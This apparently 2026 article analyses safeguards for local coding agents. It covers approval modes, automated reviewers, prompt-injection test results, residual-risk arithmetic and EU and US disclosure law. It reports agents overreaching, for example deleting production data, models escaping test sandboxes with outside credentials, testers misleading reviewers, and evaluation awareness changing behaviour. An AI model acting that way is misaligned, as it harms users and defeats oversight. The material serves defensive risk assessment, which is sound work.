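The 7% miss rate is probably too low because it includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. On the unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on that set had also started at 12%, it would have fallen to just under 8%. All the attacks were synthetic and deliberately hostile, so they don't cover the ordinary misunderstandings that cause many real accidents. Anthropic warns against treating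 7% as the miss rate in normal use.

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

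This comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use. The percentages are therefore not rates of harm per session. Users may also choose different modes for different work, and the safety systems may flag the two kinds of session for different reasons. The result is consistent with the tester study, but it cannot show that auto mode caused the difference.

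OpenAI's test figures for Auto-review look similar. Trębacz and colleagues report that it denied 90.3% of synthetic overreach and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections involving remote code, stolen secrets or external uploads. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers the second figure to 90.2%, although they say most of the extra misses were not serious enough to deny. OpenAI and Anthropic used different cases, so the figures can't be used to rank the two products.

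Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This measures convenience more than safety, since users approve some things they shouldn't. The researchers found that testers could sometimes mislead the reviewer, and they do not expect this kind of system to give firm guarantees. Independent tests have also raised doubts about auto mode. Yan cites one of them, AmPermBench, which found that auto mode missed actions after deliberately ambiguous requests.

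### When nobody approves

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. Explicit deny and ask rules still apply in bypass mode, and Claude Code tries to catch commands that would delete the home folder or another critical directory.

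*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of its 290 reports of file damage, or about 28%. This is close to Anthropic's 25%, but the two figures describe different groups of users. Calculating the added risk would require knowing how many sessions without file damage also used automatic approval.

Running an agent without approval can be sensible if the isolation is strong. Codex lets users turn off approval prompts but keep the sandbox on, so the agent works within the sandbox's limits and cannot request permission to exceed them. Its full-access option, by contrast, also removes the sandbox. An agent with no approver may be safer in a disposable virtual machine with no credentials and a closed network than on an ordinary laptop whose owner approves 200 commands a day.

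### Which actions still need a person

An automated reviewer is the better default for the long run of routine commands, where people stop reading. A person should decide when a mistake would be hard to reverse or when only a person can say whether the action has permission. This second reason matters because consent is what Anthropic's classifier most often got wrong. The following actions qualify:

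- deploying to production, changing a production database or deleting data that has no separate backup
- overwriting shared Git history
- sending private code or data to a new destination, or to any place that outsiders can read
- granting access or creating credentials
- merging a change, publishing a package or sending a message in the user's name
- changing the agent's own permissions, hooks or MCP servers, which NVIDIA would have users do only by hand

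Approval is safest when it is enforced by the system that the action affects. If the Git host requires a second person's approval, the requirement applies however the agent words its command. An ask rule in the harness is a useful second check, but it works only if it matches the action correctly.

The virtual machine proposed for the example laptop already rightly leaves some of these decisions to the developer, who has to review and push the agent's work. Inside the machine, the developer could use auto mode for routine commands and add an ask rule for the tool that posts to the issue tracker. This setup also removes the threat model's weakest assumption, that the developer reads every command before approving it.

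### Making the decision informed

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of an approval prompt on 80 participants, 20 per version. Each participant judged six safe and six unsafe requests. Some unsafe requests looked harmless unless the participant connected them with earlier steps. For example, the agent might ask to send an approved recipient a file built from data that the user had said not to share.

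| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

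Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of reorganising that information is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

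The best-performing prompt quotes the user's original restriction, gives the exact action, describes its combined effect with earlier steps, and links each claim to the evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the user can undo the action. Suppose the developer on the example laptop asks the agent to post the number of failed log-ins to a ticket. An ordinary prompt might ask only whether to attach `errors.csv` to ticket 418. An informed version would show:

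- **Your instruction:** "Post the total only. No customer details."
- **Action:** Attach `errors.csv` to ticket 418, which people outside the company can read.
- **Effect:** The agent built this file from customer records. Attaching it would share 2,140 email addresses.
- **Undo:** You can delete the attachment, but you cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.
- **Evidence:** Open the step that created the file.

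The harness should write this from its own record of what happened, because a misled agent may describe its action misleadingly. That record can also have gaps, so the prompt should show when the harness does not know where a file came from. In a separate test, the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests that depended on several linked steps, whether they saw the full log or the reorganised version.

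At 33 seconds each, ten informed decisions a day would take less than six minutes, but 200 would take nearly two hours. If a team's developers face dozens of these prompts a day, the team should narrow the agent's access or improve the sandbox before asking them to read faster.

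## Estimating the risk that remains

Even with a virtual machine, an automated reviewer and a careful developer, some harmful actions will get through. A deployer deciding whether to accept this risk needs a rough idea of how often such actions will happen and how much damage they will do. A label such as "medium risk" doesn't help much, because nobody can check it or say what would change it. Splitting the estimate into separate parts lets people check each one.

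For prompt injection, the parts are:

- exposures: the number of outside documents the agent reads in a year (N)
- hostile share: the fraction of those documents that contain an attack (h)
- success rate: the chance that one hostile document leads to a harmful action with the controls switched on (s)
- reach: what the agent can read, change or contact when that happens
- loss: what the damage costs, including damage to other people

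The first three parts determine how often attacks succeed. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is N × h × s. If the documents are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − h × s)^N. Reach and loss determine how much harm each successful attack does.

Some of these parts are much easier to estimate than others. The exposures and the reach come from the inventory, and the owners of the data and systems can roughly estimate the loss in money. The hostile share is usually a guess. The success rate has to come from tests, and published rates for current agents range from zero to well over half.

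### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The most favourable result comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, and published in August 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, for 720 runs per model. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

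| Model and harness | Permission mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code 2.1.205 | Auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code 2.1.205 | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex 0.144.5 | Auto-review | 5.83% (about 42 of 720) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex 0.144.5 | Full access | 19.03% (about 137 of 720) |

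These were the latest public versions on 17 July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at high effort. Both harnesses used the same browser integration, a thin set of MCP tools that Trajectory Labs had written for Chrome, so the test left out any safeguards in the two companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic advises treating the results as a measurement of the underlying model. OpenAI's models did worse on tasks that involved operating a browser, so the 5.83% may not apply to a deployment that never uses one.

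The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7. None of the models in the table had faced them before, but the choice of target could still have affected the comparison. Other Claude models may share Opus 4.7's weaknesses, which would make the test harder for them. But Anthropic also had time to correct those weaknesses in its later models, which would make the test easier.

Anthropic noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before publication, which could change the results. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly or published a rerun of the test, so the 5.83% figure is for a version that is now several months old.

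The test reveals little about auto mode itself, as the second row of the table shows. With no reviewer, the Claude models failed in about 0.09% of runs, which would be two failures in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models, so auto mode had almost nothing to catch. Auto-review had more to catch, and its success rate was about 70% lower than that of full access.

### What zero successes shows

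An attack that never succeeded in a test may still succeed later. The usual way to allow for this is to calculate how high the true success rate could plausibly be. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. It is roughly 3/n.

The 720 runs consist of 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If all the runs were independent, the limit would be about 0.4%. But a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again, so the repeats provide less information than new attacks would. If the repeats provide no information, n is 72 and the limit is about 4%.

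Another set of results suggests that repeated attempts add much less than they would if each were independent. On a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, 15 of them would succeed at least once in about 38% of cases. Anthropic reported a rate of 20.0% for 15 attempts in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the report on testing published with the model. The gap suggests that successes cluster in scenarios where a model is weak, so more attempts in other scenarios achieve little.

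The 4% limit is therefore the safer one to use. Even that could be too low if the 72 scenarios rely on a few shared techniques, because there would then be fewer than 72 separate tests. Combining the runs of all three Claude models wouldn't add separate tests, since they all faced the same scenarios.

The true rate for attacks of this kind may be far below 0.4%, which is an upper limit rather than a best guess. Both limits apply only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test, so neither covers an attack that somebody designs against the tested system.

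### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test runs a set list of attacks against each model. It is easy to repeat and allows comparisons between models, but a model can do well on known attacks and still fail against new ones. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the system responds and revises the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argued for adaptive testing after stronger adaptive attacks got past existing defences against prompt injection. Anthropic cites the paper in its system card when warning that fixed datasets can give "a false sense of security".

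Many tests fall between fixed and adaptive. The Trajectory Labs attacks were tuned on Opus 4.7, then run unchanged on the models in the results. Anthropic's coding test uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through repeated trials. It first refines its attacks on earlier models in the same 40 scenarios and is then allowed 200 attempts at each scenario against the new model.

The July 2026 card gives these results for Opus 5 and its predecessor, both with extended thinking. Probes, an added safeguard, scan what the agent reads for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

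| Test | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Shade coding test | 200 | 23 of 40 scenarios | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Shade coding test with probes | 200 | 15 of 40 scenarios | 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Browser test in Claude Cowork | 10 | 81 of 129 scenarios | 11 of 129 scenarios |
| Browser test with auto mode | 10 | 1 of 129 scenarios | 0 of 129 scenarios |

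The rows that give a number of scenarios count those in which at least one attempt succeeded. The success rate per attempt is also accurate, but it makes the risk look much smaller. In the coding test without probes, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in about a third of the scenarios.

The browser test is better evidence for auto mode than the Trajectory Labs evaluation, because some of the unprotected models in the browser test were vulnerable to attack. Attackers succeeded in 71 of the 129 scenarios against Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards but in none with auto mode on, so the safeguards must have made the difference. By the same calculation as before, the true success rate with auto mode on could still be as high as about 2% if only the 129 scenarios are independent.

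Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up the agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is fair for someone who repeatedly attacks one company, but weaker for a product that anyone can install. An attacker can practise on their own copy of Claude Code as often as they like, then publish only the version of the attack that works. Even a single document read by the victim's agent could be the result of hundreds of trials.

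Gray Swan's benchmark gives some idea of how much it helps attackers to tailor attacks to a model. Its attacks come from public competitions in which people try to mislead particular models. According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the targeted models usually do worse on the benchmark because the attacks often suit them. Anthropic now leaves those models out of its comparison, which covers 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. This makes the comparison fairer, but the published rates therefore describe attacks written for other models.

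Attack success rates also vary with the kind of work. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment, with up to 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A deployer whose agent edits code and uses a browser needs the figures for both settings.

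The models have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% of the time within 100. The 2026 benchmark uses different attacks, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test it reports. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and a deployer who uses either will need to look up the figures for that model.

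Feng and colleagues found much higher rates in a broader test of 212 tasks with permission checks off. They verified harm in 20.9% of eligible tasks for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and 63.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. They ran each task four times and counted it as harmful if any run caused harm. Some tasks also included a dangerous request from the user, unlike the Trajectory Labs scenarios. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the 63.6% and the 19.03% that Trajectory Labs measured for GPT-5.6 Sol with full access.

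Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic found signs of this awareness shaping a concrete choice in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. It criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of which way the behaviour changed. Those audits did not test prompt injection, but they are a reason to expect behaviour in ordinary use to differ somewhat from test results.

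### The example laptop

Suppose the developer on the example laptop has switched to auto mode but hasn't yet moved the agent into a virtual machine, so the production cloud token is still in the home folder. The agent reads 11,000 outside documents a year. If 1 in 10,000 of them is hostile, a rate invented for this example, it reads 1.1 hostile documents a year.

Three success rates cover the plausible range. The first two, 0.4% and 4%, are the upper limits from the Trajectory Labs result. The third, 60%, is the low end of the range that Security Arsenal's *Prompt Injection Hijacks Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) gives for an attack designed against auto mode. The middle row of the table shows the chance of at least one success in a year, and the other rows show how that chance changes if the guess about hostile documents is wrong by a factor of ten.

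| Hostile share | Success rate 0.4% | Success rate 4% | Success rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 4% | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 36% | 99.9% |

With the hostile share held at 1 in 10,000, the annual chance ranges from less than 1 in 200 to almost 1 in 2, depending on the success rate. Uncertainty about the number of documents matters far less, because the developer can count them and is unlikely to be wrong by more than about a factor of two. The hostile share could matter as much as the success rate, and no test result narrows it down.

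Real attackers will vary in skill. Suppose one hostile document in ten carries an attack tailored to auto mode, with a 60% success rate, and the other nine carry ordinary attacks that succeed 0.4% of the time. The average success rate is then 6.4%, the annual chance of at least one success is about 7%, and the tailored attacks account for 94% of the expected successes. Halving the success rate of the ordinary attacks would hardly change the total, so the developer should mainly ask whether anybody has a reason to write an attack for this product and get it in front of this team.

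The formula also treats the documents as independent. If an attacker compromises the documentation of a popular package, the agent may read the same hostile text 30 times in a week. For the same average number of hostile documents, this clustering makes a year with no attack more likely, but it also makes a year with many attacks worse.

### Removing the cloud token

The loss figures are also invented. Suppose a successful attack costs the company $1,000,000 if the agent can reach the token, which gives access to production. Without the token, the attacker gets the private source code and whatever else is on the laptop, and the company loses $50,000. For simplicity, assume every successful attacker takes the most valuable thing within reach.

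| Success rate | Expected successes a year | Expected annual loss with the token | Expected annual loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.0044 | $4,400 | $220 |
| 4% | 0.044 | $44,000 | $2,200 |
| 60% | 0.66 | $660,000 | $33,000 |

Removing the token doesn't change the chance of a successful attack, but it makes the expected loss 20 times smaller in every row. If attackers succeed 60% of the time, the expected loss without the token is $33,000, which is less than the $44,000 expected with the token and a 4% success rate.

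Removing the token saves this much only if the other route to production, through the SSH key and the Git host, is also closed. If the host doesn't require a second person's review, the loss would be much closer to $1,000,000 even without the token.

Averages can also hide what matters to a small company. Here, an expected loss of $44,000 a year comes from a 4% annual chance of losing about a million dollars. A company that could not survive that loss should give more weight to its size than to the average.

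### Why reach is often the better thing to reduce

Anyone can check whether a production token has been removed from a laptop. Once it has, even an attacker with full control of the agent can't use it, and that protection remains after the next model update. A low attack success rate is harder to verify and applies only to a particular model, harness version and set of attacks. A new attack technique can raise it quickly.

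Reducing reach also limits the damage from causes that a prompt-injection test doesn't measure, such as a malicious update to the formatter.

The vendors don't expect attack success rates to stay at zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for its managed agents says model behaviour is not a security control and recommends limiting network access to the destinations the agent needs. Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but wanted more independent confirmation of the 0 in 720 result. He responded to the evaluation by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

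This approach has limits because a coding agent has to read and change the code it works on, and a deployer can't remove that access without giving up the agent. A low attack success rate is still useful for whatever the agent must be able to access.

### Harm without an attacker

Mistakes and overreach need their own estimate. Here the exposures are the agent's tasks, and the rate of dangerous actions per task replaces the hostile share. Suppose the developer gives the agent 20 tasks a day, or 4,400 a year, and the agent attempts a seriously harmful action in 1 task in 1,000, which is another invented figure. If the automated reviewer misses 17% of these actions, as Anthropic's did in March 2026 on a small sample of real overreach, about 0.75 harmful actions a year will go ahead on average. The chance of at least one is about 53%, higher than the worst case in the middle row of the prompt-injection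 table.

The weak point in this estimate is the rate per task at which a model exceeds its limits. Anthropic tests for this by placing its models in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with no attacker present. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic published another evaluation, Siren, on 24 November 2026. It used routine tasks, and the rates were 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models.

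The results consistently show that newer models overreach much less. They can't be used to estimate how often a model overreaches per task in normal use, because the researchers built the scenarios to tempt the models and ran Siren without the safeguards in the released products. A company can get a better estimate from its own records by counting how often the reviewer blocked an action that would have done real damage, then adding the incidents that got through. Even a few months of one team's records would be more relevant than a rate from a sandbox with weaker safeguards, though they would leave out any harm that nobody noticed.

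### Why layers do not simply multiply

A deployer who combines two controls can multiply their miss rates only if the controls fail independently, meaning that the second is just as good at catching the dangerous actions the first missed as the ones it caught. In that case, two controls that each miss 10% of dangerous actions should together miss 1%.

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers allows a check, because a person and auto mode both judged the same dangerous commands. The counts are:

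| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone let through 116 commands, or 11.0%. The people let through 86.4%. If the two sets of decisions were independent, multiplying these rates gives 9.5% passing both, or about 100 commands. The actual number was 110, or 10.4%. Adding human review to auto mode therefore stopped only 6 more commands, instead of the expected 16 or so.

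The human check added less protection than hoped, mainly because people missed 86% of dangerous commands. A check that weak can't add much, even if its errors are independent of auto mode's. But people also did worse on the commands where they could have helped, blocking about 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. A likely reason is that people and auto mode judged the same text, so the commands that auto mode misclassified as harmless tended to look harmless to people too.

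The combined miss rate is the first control's miss rate multiplied by the second control's miss rate on the cases the first one missed. In this study, that is 11.0% × 94.8%, or 10.4%. Measuring the 94.8% requires testing both controls on the same cases.

Anthropic argues that auto mode's two layers fail independently because the probes examine incoming data and the classifier examines outgoing actions. An attack does have to get past both, and checking at different points makes shared failures less likely. But this doesn't guarantee statistical independence, since an attacker can look for wording that gets past both.

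The coding test shows how much a layer's value can depend on the attacks that reach it. Probes cut the share of successful attempts by about 70% for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with extended thinking. For Mythos 5, they cut it by only about 9%, from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Applying the Opus 5 reduction to Mythos 5 would have greatly underestimated the remaining risk.

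Combining controls works better when they fail for different reasons. A pretext that misleads both the developer and the reviewer does not affect a firewall, although all three can fail together if a permitted site accepts uploads. When a deployer has only separate miss rates, the cautious estimate for the combination is the lowest single rate. For the person and auto mode together, that estimate would have been 11.0%, close to the 10.4% in the study.

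## What law and official guidance require vendors to tell users

To estimate the remaining risk, a deployer needs facts that the vendor holds, such as default settings, test results and known attacks. The laws described here require vendors to tell users some of this, but none requires them to publish an attack success rate. Security agencies ask vendors to disclose more, but their advice is not binding.

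### Which local agents the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware that a company supplies commercially in the EU and that people will foreseeably connect to a device or network. A free product can still count as commercially supplied, for example when the company uses it to sell other services.

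The European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act in July 2026, which isn't legally binding but which authorities will probably follow. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), software is in scope if users download or install it and can run it on their own systems. Software that runs remotely is generally out of scope. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI all appear to be in scope when installed on a laptop, while an agent used only through a web page usually would not be.

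The model runs on a server but can still count as part of the product. The Act includes remote processing if the manufacturer is responsible for the software and the product would lose a function without it. Anthropic's model service seems to meet both conditions for Claude Code. If a harness calls an unrelated company's model, the model service is probably not part of the product, because the Act excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility.

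According to Orrick, open-source software is also in scope if its publisher charges for it or uses it to make money from other products or services. An open-source agent that leads users to the same company's paid models is therefore probably covered, but a volunteer's free MCP server is not.

The Act imposes stricter assessment on some "important" products, including browsers, password managers and operating systems. It does not list local agents as important. The Codex app contains a browser, but the Act categorises products only by their core function. A vendor can therefore normally assess its own agent and declare compliance without an outside examiner.

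### What Annex II requires vendors to tell users

From 11 December 2027, vendors must provide the information listed in the Act's Annex II with each product, including the product's intended purpose, its security properties, instructions for secure use, a contact for reporting vulnerabilities and the date support ends. Vendors must also explain how changes to the product can affect the security of data, which matters for agents whose default settings change from month to month.

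Point 5 of the annex comes closest to requiring disclosure of residual risk. The vendor must describe "any known or foreseeable circumstance" that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks, whether people use the product as intended or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. For a local agent, candidates include:

- reading text from strangers while holding credentials for important systems
- running with permission checks bypassed
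- continuing without a sandbox when the sandbox fails to start
- relying on a user who approves prompts without reading them

Vendors could dispute whether these risks are "significant" by pointing to tests in which attacks rarely or never succeeded. The Act defines a significant risk as one with "a high likelihood of an incident that could lead to a severe negative impact", but doesn't specify whether to judge likelihood for one user or for all of them. The earlier estimate for the example laptop gave 0.0044 successful attacks a year at the most favourable success rate, which would be about 440 a year across 100,000 similar laptops. A vendor that wants to be safe under either reading should disclose the circumstance.

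Harm without an attacker may also count as an incident under the Act. The Act uses the definition in another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, which covers any event that compromises the availability, integrity or confidentiality of data. An agent mistakenly deleting a user's files could fit that definition.

Users won't necessarily receive the analysis behind these statements. The vendor must write a cybersecurity risk assessment, but it belongs in technical documentation that authorities can request. Annex II requires clear and understandable information, but not miss rates or test reports. The vendor must keep this information available for at least ten years, so a vendor that overwrites its documentation every month would need an archive.

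Disclosure also doesn't make an unsafe product lawful. According to Orrick's summary of the Commission's guidance, a manufacturer can't judge residual risk by its own risk tolerance or commercial strategy. If the available safeguards can't address a risk adequately, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. A vendor therefore can't just list prompt injection as an accepted risk and leave users to deal with it.

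Products on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from most of these duties until they are substantially modified. An update counts as a substantial modification if it changes the product's intended purpose, significantly alters its security risks or affects its compliance with the Act's essential requirements. Giving an existing agent control of the user's desktop might qualify, but a routine bug fix would not. Orrick notes that even a substantial modification doesn't require the manufacturer to bring all of an older product into compliance.

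### Reporting duties since September 2026

One part of the Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those in products sold before that date. Reports go through one platform to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The deadlines are:

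| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and where appropriate all users, and tell them about any steps they need to take. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this notice. If the manufacturer doesn't inform users in good time, the CSIRT may do so.

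The deadlines run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware. According to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment reaches a reasonable degree of certainty. When the platform opened, it did not record when manufacturers became aware, so they need their own records to prove it.

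A vulnerability is "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it in somebody's system without permission. A security firm's demonstration on its own machines wouldn't trigger the duty. The theft of a real user's files through a poisoned web page might, because the Act defines a vulnerability as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition doesn't depend on which security boundaries the vendor has promised to enforce. A vendor could reply that all language models are susceptible to prompt injection and that this is not a flaw in its product. The Act doesn't name prompt injection, so it is unclear how authorities will respond.

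The reporting duty more clearly covers malicious code in an official release, because an incident is severe if it has led, or could lead, to the introduction or execution of malicious code in the product. The Amazon Q release of July 2025 came before the duty began, but a vendor would probably have to report a similar release today, even if a syntax error stopped the code from running.

Breaches of the reporting duty can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, the article on fines is not among the provisions that apply early, so as the Act is worded, these fines are available only from 11 December 2027.

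Open-source stewards, organisations that support open-source projects meant for commercial use, have lighter duties under the Act and face no fines. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes the platform as for manufacturers and, "once applicable", stewards. The Act brings forward only the manufacturers' reporting article, so the stewards' reporting duty appears to begin in December 2027.

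### Liability for defective software

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. Member states implement it through national law, so the details of a claim depend on the country.

The old directive did not make clear whether software was a product. The new one explicitly covers software, however the company supplies it, so it can apply to remote services as well as installed programs. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

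The directive covers only some of the harm a local agent can do. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. Someone whose agent deletes their family photographs may therefore have a claim, but a company that loses its source code doesn't. The directive doesn't cover the theft of confidential data, although other laws may provide a remedy.

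A warning doesn't remove liability. Courts ask whether the product provides the safety people are entitled to expect, and they can consider its instructions and presentation. But the directive's recitals, which explain how to read it, state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The manufacturer also can't exclude its liability in a contract with the injured person.

A court may still reduce the compensation if a user ignores a clear warning and contributes to the damage through their own fault. It may not reduce what the manufacturer owes merely because a third party, such as the writer of a malicious web page, helped to cause the damage. Publishing a warning can also make it harder for the manufacturer to argue that the defect was undiscoverable when the product was released.

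### Security claims under US law

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, but it does not list security facts that software vendors must disclose. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. Companies also need a reasonable basis for objective claims before they make them.

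A vendor might advertise that its sandbox keeps personal files private when the default settings let commands read almost the whole disk. Explaining the default deep in the documentation may not be enough, because the FTC considers the overall impression an advertisement gives and doesn't assume that fine print corrects a misleading headline.

The FTC's case against Zoom, the video-meeting company, shows how this applies to software on a user's computer. In a complaint announced in November 2020, the FTC alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could give it access to customers' meetings. It also alleged that a Mac update had secretly installed a web server. The server bypassed a safeguard in Apple's Safari browser that asked users before opening the Zoom app, and it stayed on the computer after they deleted the app.

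Zoom settled, and the FTC finalised the order in 2021. The order bars Zoom from misrepresenting its security and requires a security programme with regular outside assessments. No court ruled on the allegations, but the case is still a useful precedent for local agents because it concerned both a false claim about protection and an undisclosed way around an approval prompt. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of section 5, but it can seek penalties if the company later violates an order.

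The FTC opened an investigation into AI developers in summer 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in October. An unnamed source described to Axios what the subpoenas request. On 1 October, Keith (2026) wrote in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations, so the investigation is not evidence that either company's security claims are deceptive.

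### Official advice on agents and prompt injection

Government guidance recommends more disclosure than these laws clearly require. The *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), endorsed by cyber agencies from 18 countries, advise developers to tell users clearly about known limitations, potential failure modes and the parts of security that users are responsible for. Britain's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) contains similar advice. Both documents cover AI systems in general, so vendors have to work out how they apply to agents with local file and command access.

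In its December 2025 article on prompt injection, the NCSC advises organisations to design systems around the risk that remains after mitigation, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice if a system can't tolerate that risk. A vendor following this advice would tell customers which uses to avoid.

NIST has concentrated on measurement and technical safeguards. Its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes designing systems on the assumption that prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted material. In a January 2025 experiment, NIST researchers raised the attack success rate against one agent from 11% to 81% by developing new attacks for it. That agent is now old, but the result supports asking vendors how hard their testers tried. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on securing agents, but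 this request created no duties for vendors.

### Binding duties by date

The table covers only binding law. The Product Liability Directive appears because it affects the value of a warning, although it doesn't prescribe one.

| Duty | Who owes it | What must be said | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents (Cyber Resilience Act) | Manufacturer | To the CSIRT and ENISA: what happened, how serious it is, and any remedies | 11 September 2026, including for older products |
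| Inform users of those events (Cyber Resilience Act) | Manufacturer | What happened and, where necessary, how users can protect themselves | 11 September 2026, including for older products |
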